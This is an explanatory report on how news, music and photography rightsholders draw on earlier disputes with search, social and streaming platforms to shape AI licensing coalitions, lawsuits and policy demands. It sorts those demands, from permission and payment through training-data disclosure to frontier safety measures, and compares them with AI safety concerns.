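# How earlier platform disputes shape creative-sector coalitions on AI policy

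## What do creators and publishers want from AI companies?

Creative-sector groups are the associations, unions and alliances that represent news publishers, record companies, stock image libraries and individual writers, musicians and photographers. Generative AI systems, which produce text, images or music on request, depend on very large collections of these people's work. Since 2023 the groups have sued AI developers, signed licences with them and lobbied legislators about them. Many had already fought internet platforms over search, news aggregation, file sharing, streaming and image search, and they brought allies and bargaining habits from those disputes into AI policy. Some of their demands, especially for disclosure and outside inspection, sound like those of people worried about dangerous AI. Whether the demands are actually the same depends on who can see which information and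 how they can act on it.

### Who is asking

News publishers earn their money from subscriptions, advertising and licence fees. In the United States, the News/Media Alliance, America's Newspapers and Digital Content Next represent them. A recorded song carries two copyrights, one in the composition, which a music publisher usually controls, and one in the recording, which a record label usually controls. The National Music Publishers' Association represents the publishers, and the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) represents the labels. Photography includes freelancers, with groups such as Professional Photographers of America, and stock libraries such as Getty Images, which license pictures in bulk to media companies and advertisers.

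In all three trades the owner of a work is often not the person who made it. A newspaper normally owns what its staff reporters write. A songwriter may sign rights over to a publisher, while a photographer may keep the copyright and let a library sell licences for a share of the fee. "Rightsholder" here means the owner and "creator" means the maker. Money paid to a rightsholder may not reach the creator. The Copyright Alliance (2026), an umbrella group for copyright owners, cites several AI deals in a court brief, all between organisations: the Associated Press with OpenAI, the New York Times with Amazon, Universal and Warner with Stability AI, and Getty with Perplexity. A licence fee paid to a publisher does not address the concern of the creator who wrote that AI tools were "actively threatening my ability to get jobs in my field", in one of the more than 10,000 comments behind the U.S.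 Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025).

Creators do not all side with rightsholders. In November 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan, Sidney Stein, accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in the combined copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists news, record and music-publishing associations on the plaintiffs' side, along with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guilds. The Authors Guild is a plaintiff, but another authors' organisation, Authors Alliance, backed OpenAI, as did library associations and the musician Trevor Lawrence Jr.

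### Two uses of the same work

An AI company can use an article or a song at two quite different moments.

The first is training, for which developers download works, convert them to other formats and filter them, making copies at each step. The model starts as a network of random numbers, called weights. Software runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the expected one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the billions of weights capture patterns that apply to new requests. The weights don't store articles as separate files, but they retain some passages almost word for word, which researchers call memorization. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a study in which one language model, GPT-J 6B, had memorized at least one per cent of a training set of more than 200 million documents.

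The second moment comes after release, when a user asks a question and the product searches for the answer, a process called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The Office gives the example of a user who asks the assistant Claude which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys. Claude writes search queries, a search engine runs them, the system pulls the full text of the top results (from CBS, Billboard and others), and Claude uses those articles to write a reply. Some products fetch pages live in this way and others draw on a database that the developer filled beforehand, but both methods make copies.

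News publishers care especially about retrieval, since a reader who gets an AI summary may never open the article. In October 2026, the news plaintiffs suing OpenAI and Microsoft filed a brief arguing that neither training nor retrieval on their articles is fair use, and that they never gave an implied licence (PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

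Training is also harder to trace than retrieval. One article's influence on billions of weights is very hard to isolate, so an owner who wants to know whether a work was used has to ask what the training data included. For retrieval, the company can log which page was used and when.

### Four ideas from copyright law

**Fair use** is the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. The copier has to prove that it applies, and judges decide case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the work's market or value. A parody of a song, for example, can be fair use because it borrows for a new purpose, which courts call "transformative".

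The European Union instead has a written rule, the **text and data mining exception**. Article 4 of its copyright directive requires member states to allow copying of lawfully accessible works for computer analysis. The purpose can be commercial, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive*. When the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that compiles image datasets, the court in Hamburg found that the dataset fell within such an exception, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026).

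Owners can opt out of Article 4 by expressly reserving the right, for example through "machine-readable means" for material online. A newspaper might add an instruction to its site's code for AI crawlers to keep away. Owners have to do this work themselves, and it is harder in some trades than others. A photographer whose picture has spread to a thousand other sites cannot attach a notice to every copy.

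Under **collective licensing**, one body licenses the works of many owners and shares out the money. A radio station, for example, can pay ASCAP, an American society for songwriters and music publishers, instead of negotiating with each of them. The venture capital firm a16z told the Copyright Office that applying such a scheme to AI would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year if individual owners received more than a negligible sum. Getty Images answered that licences for content on the necessary scale are "already readily available". Both companies have money at stake. Getty's claim looks strongest in fields where a few large catalogues cover much of the work, and no one has such a catalogue for the open web. Music models were the largest group that the organisation Fairly Trained had certified as fully licensed when the Office wrote. The Office thought voluntary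 licensing was feasible in some cases but perhaps not all, and advised letting the market develop without government intervention for now.

### Where American law stands

Whether training a generative model is fair use remains unsettled. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of US Copyright Litigation v. AI companies* (2026) counted 128 suits by 19 July, and a survey cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026) put the number above 150 by mid-November. Kupferschmid (2026) writes in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* that most of the suits depend on fair use.

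In June 2025, two federal trial judges in California ruled for AI developers on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that copying books to train Claude was fair use, but that downloading pirated books to keep in a permanent "central library" was not. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the other judge found that Meta's training was also fair use, even on pirated copies, but largely because the authors presented so little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

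The two judges disagreed over which market harms count. A model might never reproduce a given gardening book but generate hundreds of competing ones. The *Kadrey* judge thought that this "market dilution" could weigh decisively against fair use in another case, while the *Bartz* judge took a narrower view. The Copyright Office agrees with the *Kadrey* judge, but some scholars reject the idea. Rightsholders also argue that unlicensed training destroys sales of training licences. The Copyright Alliance therefore fills its brief with licensing deals, which bring in income and are also evidence that there is a market to harm.

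In September 2026, the first appeals court to rule on AI training ruled against the developer. Writing for the Third Circuit in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held that Ross, a start-up, could not use case summaries from Westlaw, a legal research service, to train a direct competitor. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. The decision may have limited reach, however, because Ross's system only returned passages from existing judicial opinions, and the court pointed out that it was "not a generative AI".

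Judge Stein is next to consider the fair use question, which the parties in the OpenAI litigation have asked him to decide without a trial. The Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in September. Congress has passed no law on AI and copyright, and the White House has asked it to leave the fair use question to the courts. According to *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026), Congress can either legislate on licensing or opt-outs in 2027 or keep waiting for judges to rule.

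### Five kinds of demand

With the law so unsettled, the groups ask for many things at once, and they often use one word, such as "transparency" or "accountability", for quite different requests. The table sorts the requests into five kinds, based on where information goes and what the recipient can do with it. None of the groups proposed this classification.

| Kind of demand | Who receives the information | What it is about | What decision it can change |
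|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Permission and payment | The rightsholder, in negotiation | Which works a developer wants, and for what use | Whether the developer gets a licence, and at what price |
| 2. Training-data disclosure | A copyright office, rightsholders or the public | What went into a model | Whether to sue or to seek a licence |
| 3. Usage reporting | The rightsholder or a collecting body | Which works a product retrieves, quotes or relies on after training | How much to pay, and to whom |
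| 4. Labels on AI output; control of voice and likeness | The audience, the person imitated, the hosting platform | Whether a machine made something, and whom it imitates | Whether to believe it, remove it or sue over it |
| 5. Frontier safety measures | A regulator, an independent auditor, sometimes the public | What the most capable models can do and how they fail | Whether a company may release a model, or must fix or withdraw it |

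The demand for permission and payment is the oldest of these demands. A group can want permission more than payment: a better rate wouldn't address the concerns of a songwriter who objects to AI music altogether.

Training-data disclosure directly helps copyright owners sue AI developers. An owner who claims that an AI output infringes a work has to show actual copying, and proof that the model trained on the work helps to show it. Proposals differ in who gets the information. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (CLEAR Act, 2026), would require developers to notify the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, of the copyrighted works they used. Owners could sue over a missing notice, according to IPWatchdog's *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works* (2026). The TRAIN Act would let an owner subpoena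 a developer's records.

Usage reporting covers how AI systems use works after training. A list of what a model trained on two years ago doesn't show a news publisher how often its articles appeared in AI answers this month. A publisher paid by use would need a running count, much as a songwriter needs to know how often stations played a song.

The fourth kind exists because copyright does not cover the harm. The Congressional Research Service notes that an AI song that imitates a singer's style and voice may not infringe copyright if it doesn't copy a particular song. Singers and actors therefore turn to state right-of-publicity laws, which protect a person's identity, and to proposals such as the NO FAKES Act. That bill would create a federal right over digital replicas and make online platforms liable if they know of an unauthorised one and fail to act.

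Frontier safety measures differ from the others because owning a copyright gives nobody a special claim to them. A legislature might require a developer to test whether its newest model could help someone build a weapon, let an outsider check the result, report serious incidents, or hold the model back. A creative-sector group that supports such a rule is acting on some other interest or as part of a bargain with allies.

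### Two senses of "safety-relevant"

Which of these demands bear on AI safety? It depends on how strictly one uses the term.

In the broad sense, a measure is safety-relevant if it lets anyone outside an AI developer inspect what the developer does. Training-data disclosure qualifies, and so does usage reporting if outsiders can check the logs. The reasonable case for counting them is that a company required to keep good records for one purpose also has them for others, and legislators who have required disclosure once may find it easier to require more.

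In the narrow sense, a measure is safety-relevant only if it helps someone detect or prevent harm from a model's behaviour, such as assisting an attack, deceiving a user, or taking damaging actions that nobody asked for. Harm here has to exclude lost sales and licence fees, or every copyright claim would qualify. A register of copyrighted works does little for safety in this sense, because a list of novels does not show whether a model will help with a cyberattack. A fuller record of training data might help safety testers look for dangerous technical material or check whether a model had already seen the answers to their tests. However, a right of access limited to copyright owners would not let testers see that record.

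An order in the music company Concord's suit against Anthropic is a borderline case. The two sides agreed in early 2025 that Anthropic would maintain guardrails against infringing outputs, with a procedure for disputes over how well they work. Guardrails are the filters, hidden instructions and extra training that developers also use to stop a model producing other objectionable material. The agreement gave a rightsholder a continuing say over how a model behaves, which a list of training data would not have done. The order fits only the broad sense, however, because the harm at issue was still infringement.

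Voice and likeness rules can protect the public as well as performers. A singer who loses work to a cloned voice suffers a commercial harm, but scammers can use the same technology to persuade a parent to send them money. A label or takedown rule that covers both uses protects both the singer and the parent, regardless of why the singer's union asked for it.

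## What did news publishers learn from search and social media?

News publishers spent the ten years before ChatGPT trying to get search engines and social networks to pay for news. Legislators in Europe, Australia and Canada supported them. Google usually paid something, while Facebook paid for a few years and then left. Many of the people who now deal with AI companies went through those disputes, and they have built alliances since 2025 to try to avoid the same mistakes.

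### Charging for snippets in Germany and Spain

The first disputes were over snippets, the line or two of text that a search engine shows under a headline. Publishers said Google was profiting from their words. Google said snippets brought readers to publishers' sites, and that any publisher could opt out.

A German law that took effect in August 2013 gave publishers a one-year exclusive right over the commercial use of their articles by search engines and news aggregators. It exempted single words and very small excerpts without saying how small. The collecting society VG Media bargained for a large group of publishers, including Axel Springer, and asked for up to 11 per cent of the related revenue. In October 2014 Google announced that it would show only headlines and links for those publishers, without text snippets or thumbnail pictures. VG Media then let Google use the snippets for free.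 Axel Springer refused to do so for four of its titles, but after two weeks it reported that traffic from Google searches had fallen by about 40 per cent and traffic from Google News by about 80 per cent, and it allowed free use for those titles too. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany could not enforce the law because the government had not notified the European Commission of the draft.

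Spain's law, in force from January 2015, did not let publishers waive the payment. Google closed the Spanish edition of Google News in December 2014, about two weeks before the law took effect. It did not reopen it until June 2022, after Spain changed the rules to let publishers negotiate individually.

### The European right and the French fines

The EU tried again in 2019, in the same copyright directive that contains the text and data mining exception. Article 15 gives press publishers two years of control over how commercial services use their articles online. It exempts links and "very short extracts", and journalists should receive an appropriate share of the income.

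France was the first country to put the right into national law, in 2019. Google responded much as it had in Germany, by saying it would show snippets only for publishers who let it do so for free. Germany's competition office had declined to intervene, but in April 2020 the French authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith. It reasoned that Google, given its share of the search market, had probably abused its position by imposing a price of zero.

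Google signed a framework agreement with a French newspaper association in January 2021, which Reuters reported was worth $76 million over three years for 121 publishers. In July 2021, France's competition authority fined Google €500 million over how it had negotiated with publishers. Google made binding commitments in 2022, including one to cooperate with an independent monitor, and in March 2024 the authority fined it another €250 million for breaking several of them. The fines went to the French state, so publishers gained only from the better offers Google made under pressure.

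The second fine, which came out of a system built to get newspapers paid for snippets, also concerned Google's chatbot Bard, later renamed Gemini. The authority found that Google had used publishers' articles to train the underlying model without telling the publishers or the authority. Until September 2023, Google also gave publishers no technical way to opt out of Bard without affecting how their work appeared in its other services. The authority did not decide whether Article 15 covers AI training, but it faulted Google for hiding this use of the articles from publishers who were trying to negotiate a price for them.

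### Australia, Canada and the threat to leave

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, which parliament passed in February 2021, relied on arbitration. The government could designate a platform, which would then have to bargain with news businesses, individually or in groups. If talks failed, each side would submit a final offer and a panel would choose one of the two. That rule discourages extreme offers, since the panel is likely to pick the other side's.

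Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia, and Facebook blocked news on its service for about a week. The government then amended the bill so that the treasurer would consider voluntary deals before designating a platform. Both companies signed deals with publishers and avoided designation. In March 2024, Facebook's parent, Meta, said it would not renew its deals. Australia's government responded that December with a plan to charge large platforms, which could offset the charge by paying publishers. Licensing proposals for AI followed in 2026.

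Canada's Online News Act of June 2023 used a similar threat of compulsory arbitration. This time Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram from August 2023 and kept the block in place. Google had said it would remove Canadian news too, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, well below the government's earlier estimate of C$172 million.

The United States never passed an equivalent. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have exempted publishers from antitrust law so that they could bargain jointly with platforms. In December 2022, Meta threatened to remove news from Facebook if Congress passed it. When California's legislature considered its own bill, Google threatened to drop links to the state's news sites, according to *Journalism Zero* (2025), a study of publishers' dealings with technology companies by Columbia University's Tow Center.

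### Two pledges of a billion dollars

While they fought these laws, the platforms also offered money voluntarily. In October 2020 Google pledged $1 billion over three years for News Showcase, a product that pays publishers to curate panels of their stories. In February 2021, the same month it blocked news in Australia, Facebook also pledged $1 billion over three years.

Neither Facebook nor Google stayed committed to news for long. In 2022 Facebook moved engineers off its News tab, a section of the app for which it had paid publishers, and chose not to renew the licences. It also closed its newsletter service and Instant Articles, a format that loaded publishers' stories inside Facebook, and laid off much of its news staff. Google made large cuts to its own news division in 2023. One former platform employee told the Tow Center that Google's Showcase deals were "1000 percent hedging against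 regulation", and that Google had chosen the countries where political pressure was highest.

Other former platform executives gave the companies' side. One said that news searches brought in almost no advertising money and that staff avoided telling publishers so. Another complained that publishers demanded payment for their articles but would never reveal how much they earned from the traffic that platforms sent them. Axel Springer's two weeks without snippets suggest that the complaint had some basis, at least while search engines were sending many readers.

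### What publishers told the Tow Center

The researchers interviewed 34 people in the United States and Europe between May and October 2024: 24 news executives, editors, product managers and AI specialists, six former platform executives, two representatives of AI companies and two AI experts. All spoke anonymously. The researchers chose people for their experience and do not claim that the answers represent the industry. The interviews are still useful here because most of these people had not taken part in AI licensing talks, so when asked about AI deals, they reasoned from their dealings with Facebook and Google.

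Many publishers had learned to treat any payment from a technology company as temporary. The chief executive of one global outlet had never expected Facebook's News tab money to last beyond the first contract. An executive whose owner had an AI licence didn't expect that money to last either and was relaxed about it, saying "we'll take the money and run". Others thought AI put more at risk. One executive said Facebook had only come between publishers and readers, whereas an AI company also makes something new out of the journalism and might eventually replace the publisher.

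News publishers came to distrust AI companies early. The head of AI at a global news organisation reported that some developers admitted training on its articles and argued that this was fair use. Another said it had checked its data and found nothing from the organisation, which the interviewee called "clearly a complete lie". The study doesn't establish who was right, but disputes like this help explain why news groups ask for disclosure so insistently.

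A former platform executive said confidential one-to-one deals were bad for the news business as a whole. Some interviewees thought the deals' real purpose was to buy off lawsuits. Others worried about outlets too small to attract an offer, such as the only newspaper in a rural part of Kentucky, whose reporting an AI company would need to answer any question about the area. One person said papers like that were unlikely to see any money because "they don't have Sam Altman's email address". Because the terms were secret, nobody outside a deal could use its price as a benchmark.

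Publishers also wanted data that platforms had rarely given them. They asked how often an AI product cited their work or used it without a citation, on which subjects, and how many readers clicked through. At least one interviewee suggested that publishers agree on minimum standards for such data and insist on them as a group. An executive with several AI deals had low expectations, having never received satisfactory data from any technology company.

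Many interviewees called for collective action, including joint bargaining where the law allows it, but few expected it to happen. An AI specialist at a chain of local papers said publishers would be far stronger as a bloc, but added, "I actually don't think that's going to happen."

News publishers disagreed about how much past experience was worth. One executive described a "shattering of a lot of the institutional memory" as people who had learned from earlier deals left the industry. An editor at another outlet took the opposite view, saying that veterans of the digital transition risked approaching every new technology with "extreme cynicism" and that newer staff had some of the most interesting ideas. Both concerns are reasonable. Veterans may recognise a short-lived subsidy more quickly than newcomers, but they may also assume that AI companies have as little use for news as Facebook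 did, when AI companies may well need it more.

Interviewees hardly discussed safety in the sense of severe harm from AI models. The researchers suggest that OpenAI's safety and governance troubles had hurt its image as a reliable partner, but note that no interviewee brought this up. The interviews weren't about AI regulation, so this silence is weak evidence of what publishers think about it. It does suggest that when publishers talked about trusting an AI company, they were thinking mostly of contracts, credit and traffic.

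### Common standards, separate deals

Within two years, publishers formed the bloc that the interviewees had doubted they would see. In February 2026 the BBC, the Financial Times, the Guardian, the Telegraph and Sky News announced SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition. The Guardian and the Telegraph are political opposites and compete for readers. CJR's early commentary *To Survive the AI Age, Publishers Are Finally Working Together* (2026) describes such cooperation as rare, though its author is a director of the Guardian's parent company and so not a neutral observer.

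SPUR grew from 36 publishers and affiliates in June to more than 80 members in over 20 countries by mid-October (Stanciuc, 2026, *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news*). The New York Times, Agence France-Presse and The Economist were among those that joined in October. In November the Daily Mail's owner, DMGT, took a seat on the board alongside the Financial Times, the Guardian and Telegraph groups, the BBC, Sky News, the European publisher Mediahuis and the Associated Press (Owen, 2026, *Daily Mail joins the coalition of publishers taking on AI news scrapers*).

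Members do not all have the same influence. Tobitt (2026), in *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion*, explains that founder members pay higher fees and sit on the board. Standard members pay less, associate members pay a nominal amount, and trade bodies join as affiliates. The American affiliates include the News/Media Alliance and Digital Content Next. Small publishers often join through such bodies. One of these, the Independent Community News Network, has 120 local outlets. Granger (2026), in *AI doesn't adhere to borders*, says this gives those outlets representation in discussions with AI companies. That partly addresses the worry about the Kentucky newspaper, though representation won't get a small paper a contract.

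SPUR's *Frequently asked questions* describes its job as developing recommended standards and best practice. SPUR does not sell licences, and members keep "full autonomy over their own commercial relationships". Douglas McCabe, the Guardian's chief strategy officer, told an industry conference in June that collective licensing would "minimise the outcome" and that SPUR wanted to maximise it. Several founders, including the Guardian, already had their own AI deals, and McCabe stressed that they had created SPUR even though they could get deals without it.

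This makes sense for large publishers with well-known names. They can expect to earn more from their own deals than from a share of a common fund, and a common standard could make each contract worth more. Competition law may be another reason, since rivals take less legal risk by agreeing on a data format than by agreeing on a price. Small publishers benefit less, because they get the standards but must still find a buyer.

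The earlier disputes also shaped the content of the standards. David Buttle, a former Financial Times executive who helps to lead SPUR, wants AI companies to pay each time their products use an article in an answer. Charging for each visit by a crawler, the software that collects pages, would earn publishers much less, because AI companies increasingly store pages and reuse them. Buttle warned in Tobitt's report that without payment per use, publishers would probably lose money on AI "as we have in search and social". In October SPUR launched its first standard, a telemetry framework for AI companies to record their uses of articles and report them to publishers.

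In *Controlling the Machines*, Sweeting (2026) sees this as a departure for the copyright industries. For decades, Sweeting argues, they hired technical experts mainly to help with lawsuits and left technology companies to write the code that decides how people use their work. The DVD was an exception, because Hollywood controlled the licence for its digital lock. A player was useless without the key, so anyone who wanted to build one had to accept the studios' terms. SPUR lacks that leverage, since an AI company can collect a great deal of journalism without joining its scheme.

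SPUR's founders also mentioned guardrails for responsible AI use among their objectives, according to CJR. The coalition has since described its aims as control, monitoring and a fair price, with better transparency of AI output as a further benefit. The scheme does not address how attackers might use a model. If SPUR succeeds, AI companies will keep better records of where their answers come from, which could benefit readers as well as publishers.

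Some publishers see little reason to join SPUR. Le Monde has licences with OpenAI, Perplexity and Meta, and its chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, asked in June what SPUR could add for a company that already deals directly with the platforms. Dreyfus also thinks collective action can make a publisher "less agile, less powerful" because everyone assumes someone else is responsible. His objection carries some weight, since Le Monde already has what SPUR's members are trying to get, but it doesn't apply to publishers who never receive an offer.

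### One licence for thousands of sites

A second alliance, Really Simple Licensing (RSL), does what McCabe advised against. It began in September 2025 with a technical standard and a collective licensing body. The standard lets website owners set conditions for crawlers, whereas ordinary crawler notices can only allow or refuse access. The licensing body, the RSL Collective, offers AI companies a blanket licence, a single contract that covers the work of every member who opts in. Publishers can withdraw particular material or decline a particular licence, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford.

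The blanket licence became active in November 2026. The collective is changing its name to the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), and Yahoo has signed as its first licensee, for an AI search engine called Scout. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* (Guaglione, 2026) describes how the licence works. Yahoo pays one fee, which rises and falls with its revenue, so a start-up would pay little at first and a successful company much more. Neither side has said how much Yahoo is paying. The collective then divides the money among publishers according to how much of an article the product used and whether it named the source, and a quick check of a fact may earn less than a fuller use, as Deck (2026) notes in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*.

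These rules address several of publishers' complaints to the Tow Center. Every member sells on the same terms, and small sites can join. The fee grows with the buyer's business, whereas Facebook paid for News tab content under fixed contracts that it could let lapse. Yahoo could still leave when its contract ends.

More than 3,000 media brands and publishers take part in the collective, according to *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026), a report on a Japanese media trade site. The Reuters Institute listed the Guardian and the Associated Press as participants when the collective had about half that number. Both also sit on SPUR's board. Belonging to both groups can make sense because a publisher can sell to the largest AI companies directly and leave the smaller buyers to the collective.

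Publishers' potential earnings from such licences are very uncertain. Mather Economics, a firm that sells analysis to publishers, estimated in November that collective licensing could bring them 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. It based the estimate on the revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither company has signed such a licence. The Tow Center recalls that critics ridiculed the arithmetic behind one earlier estimate of what platforms owed the news industry.

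### Denmark's single negotiator

Danish publishers have gone furthest in bargaining collectively. In 2021 they set up a collective management organisation, DPCMO, to license news to search engines, social media and news apps. It says it represents 99 per cent of the country's news industry, including the public broadcaster. After ChatGPT's release, DPCMO's members added generative AI and text and data mining to its mandate, so the same negotiators who had dealt with search and social media took on AI as well.

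DPCMO's agreements for snippets with the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo, Ecosia and Qwant are still interim because DPCMO and Google disagree about what the material is worth. Most social media companies and the major AI developers have not signed any agreement with DPCMO.

DPCMO went through each step that Danish law provides in its dispute with OpenAI. Its director writes in *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court* (Rønde, 2026) that OpenAI declined to negotiate seriously and that the culture minister appointed a mediator in February 2025. OpenAI refused to take part, and the mediator stepped down. DPCMO announced a lawsuit in February 2026. This is one side's account of the talks, but the minister also publicly regretted that the mediation failed.

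The suit depends partly on when any copying took place. DPCMO says OpenAI trained on Danish journalism until at least the summer of 2024. Denmark did not add the text and data mining exception to its law until the summer of 2023, and DPCMO says its members had no way to opt out before then. OpenAI would therefore need some other legal basis for any copying in Denmark before that summer. The suit covers ChatGPT's answers as well as training.

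The Reuters Institute reports that OpenAI usually signs one publisher per country, often the largest. Danish publishers have refused to be divided in that way, so no Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI when the institute wrote, while several competitors elsewhere in Europe did. The whole industry could gain if DPCMO wins in court, but if it loses, its larger members may have missed out on money.

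### Did bargaining together raise payments?

Publishers in several countries got more money. The Australian deals were secret, but Rod Sims, who chaired the competition regulator that designed the code, later estimated they were worth more than A$200 million a year. Regional papers bargained with Google and Facebook through their association, Country Press Australia, and got deals that few of them could have got alone. In Canada, Google's annual C$100 million goes to one body, which divides it among news outlets by a formula.

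In other cases, platforms withdrew and publishers lost readers as well as fees. German publishers bargained through a single society and ended up with a free licence. *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal, 2021) found that after Google News closed in Spain, its former users read about 20 per cent less news. Small publishers lost most of the traffic, while large ones were barely affected. In Canada, Media Ecosystem Observatory researchers found that a year after Meta's block, news outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. Even the Australian gains were partly temporary, since Meta's contracts ran out after about three years. Meta also turned away some outlets from the start, including the public broadcaster SBS.

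Whether publishers got paid seems to have depended less on unity than on pressure from public authorities and how much the platform needed news. Most Australian publishers signed separate contracts and did well, while the German publishers negotiated together and got nothing. In Australia and France, platforms faced consequences from public authorities if they refused to pay. Google also had more to lose than Facebook by dropping news, since people expect a search engine to find it. Meta blocked news in Australia and its business survived. Its policy chief, Nick Clegg, said at the time that the company neither took nor asked for publishers' content.

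AI companies can't easily say the same. A chatbot that answers questions about this week's events needs this week's reporting, as the Tow Center points out. Meta, for example, stopped paying for news on Facebook but has since licensed news for its AI products from Reuters and Le Monde. In November 2026 it added the magazine publisher Condé Nast (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). These are again one-to-one deals. They show that Meta will pay for news, but not that an alliance would raise the price.

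The threat of losing traffic may also be weaker now. Axel Springer gave in to Google in 2014 because it couldn't do without the readers Google sent. Google referrals to publishers have since fallen by 33 per cent worldwide in a single year, according to Reuters Institute figures in The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). A publisher that gets fewer readers from search has less to lose by refusing terms, although a small site that still gets half its traffic from Google may be unwilling to take the risk.

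A publisher can refuse, however, only if it can keep crawlers out. In May 2025, half of the 50 largest American news sites were blocking the crawler that collects training material for OpenAI, but separate Tow Center research found that several AI companies appeared to be reading pages from sites that had blocked them. About 300 publishers therefore asked Congress in September 2026 to ban disguised crawlers. The problem is worse for training because developers already have the older articles, so a publisher that blocks crawlers today protects only its future articles.

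Lawsuits may therefore push AI companies to sign deals with publishers, as the threat of arbitration pushed platforms to do in Australia. OpenAI signed two deals with news publishers before the New York Times sued it in December 2023, and 15 in the 16 months afterwards. The suit may not have caused all of them, since OpenAI was also growing fast and adding a search product that needed fresh news. But a former platform executive had seen the same pattern when Agence France-Presse sued Google in 2005 and settled for a licence in 2007. DPCMO failed to get OpenAI to negotiate and is now trying the same approach on behalf of almost an entire national press.

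## What did musicians learn from file sharing and streaming?

When file sharing began in 1999, record companies had a simpler complaint than news publishers, who had to argue that a headline and two lines of text were worth paying for. People were copying whole songs. The companies won in court but still lost about half their American revenue over the next fifteen years. They came to think that they should sue a new service early and then license it. Many musicians learned from the streaming services that followed that a fully licensed market can still pay them very little. Both groups have acted on these lessons since AI song generators appeared, and musicians are now suing both AI companies and record labels over AI.

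### Napster and a refused offer

Napster, which opened in June 1999, let people copy music files from one another's computers. The songs never passed through Napster's machines, but the company ran the central index of who had which file. The major labels sued that December. In February 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster was probably liable for its users' copying, because it knew about it, could block it and stood to profit. Napster then offered the record companies $1 billion over five years for licences. They refused, and Napster shut down its service in July.

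Instead of going back to CDs, many listeners moved to Kazaa and Grokster, which had no central index for a court to close. Between 2003 and 2008 the RIAA sued or threatened to sue about 35,000 individuals, which did some damage to its reputation. American sales of recorded music fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to less than $7 billion in 2014. Piracy contributed to the decline, but so did Apple's iTunes store, which let people buy one song for 99 cents instead of a whole album.

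The labels did better in a smaller case against MP3.com, which had copied tens of thousands of CDs so that customers who already owned a disc could play it online. They sued in January 2000, and within months a judge rejected the company's fair use defence. Four of the five majors settled for money and licences, while Universal held out and received $53.4 million. The labels have followed much the same sequence with AI companies.

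The legal fight over file sharing also shaped an AI bill. The RIAA used a special subpoena to get file sharers' names from internet providers, until an appeals court restricted the practice in 2003. The sponsors of the TRAIN Act modelled their subpoena for AI training records on the process for internet piracy, according to *Blackburn, Welch Hold Roundtable with Over 20 Artists* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office.

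### YouTube and the "value gap"

YouTube, which launched in 2005, was harder to sue because of the safe harbour in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The safe harbour exempts a site from damages for infringing material its users upload, as long as the site doesn't know about the infringement, doesn't profit directly from infringement it could control, and removes material when an owner complains. The owner has to find each copy and send a notice, and another user can upload the same song after it is removed.

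The major labels chose to license their music to YouTube. By the time Google agreed to buy the company in October 2006, three of them had quietly taken small stakes that could bring them up to $50 million from the sale, the New York Times reported. But the labels came to resent what YouTube paid for the licences. A label that refused YouTube's terms would still find its songs on the site and have to keep sending takedown notices, so threatening to refuse gave it little leverage.

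From about 2015 the labels' international federation, IFPI, campaigned against what it called the "value gap". It estimated that Spotify had paid record companies $20 per user in 2015 and YouTube less than $1. The comparison favoured the labels, since many Spotify users paid for a subscription, while most YouTube users watched for free. YouTube's business chief, Robert Kyncl, replied that it had paid the music industry more than $1 billion from advertising in a year. Kyncl has since become chief executive of Warner Music and now negotiates with AI companies on its behalf.

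Artists and labels campaigned together over the safe harbour. In June 2016 about 180 performers and songwriters, including Paul McCartney and Taylor Swift, joined the three major labels in asking Congress to change it, but Congress did not. The European Union did act, in the same 2019 directive that gave press publishers their new right. Article 17, which the labels had campaigned for, makes large upload sites directly responsible for the music their users post, unless the site has made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified. Article 18 says that authors and performers who license or transfer their rights should receive "appropriate and proportionate" pay, which gives artists a claim against companies such as labels.

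The safe harbour does not help an AI company defend its training data, because the company collected the recordings itself. That is one reason fair use matters so much in the AI cases.

### Spotify's shares and artists' royalties

Spotify needed the major labels' catalogues to launch in 2008, and the labels asked for shares as well as royalties. The trade paper *Computer Sweden* reported that the majors and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, had bought about 17 per cent of the company for less than €10,000. An artist's contract normally gives the artist a percentage of the income from their own recordings, but it rarely covers shares that the label gets by offering all its artists' recordings together.

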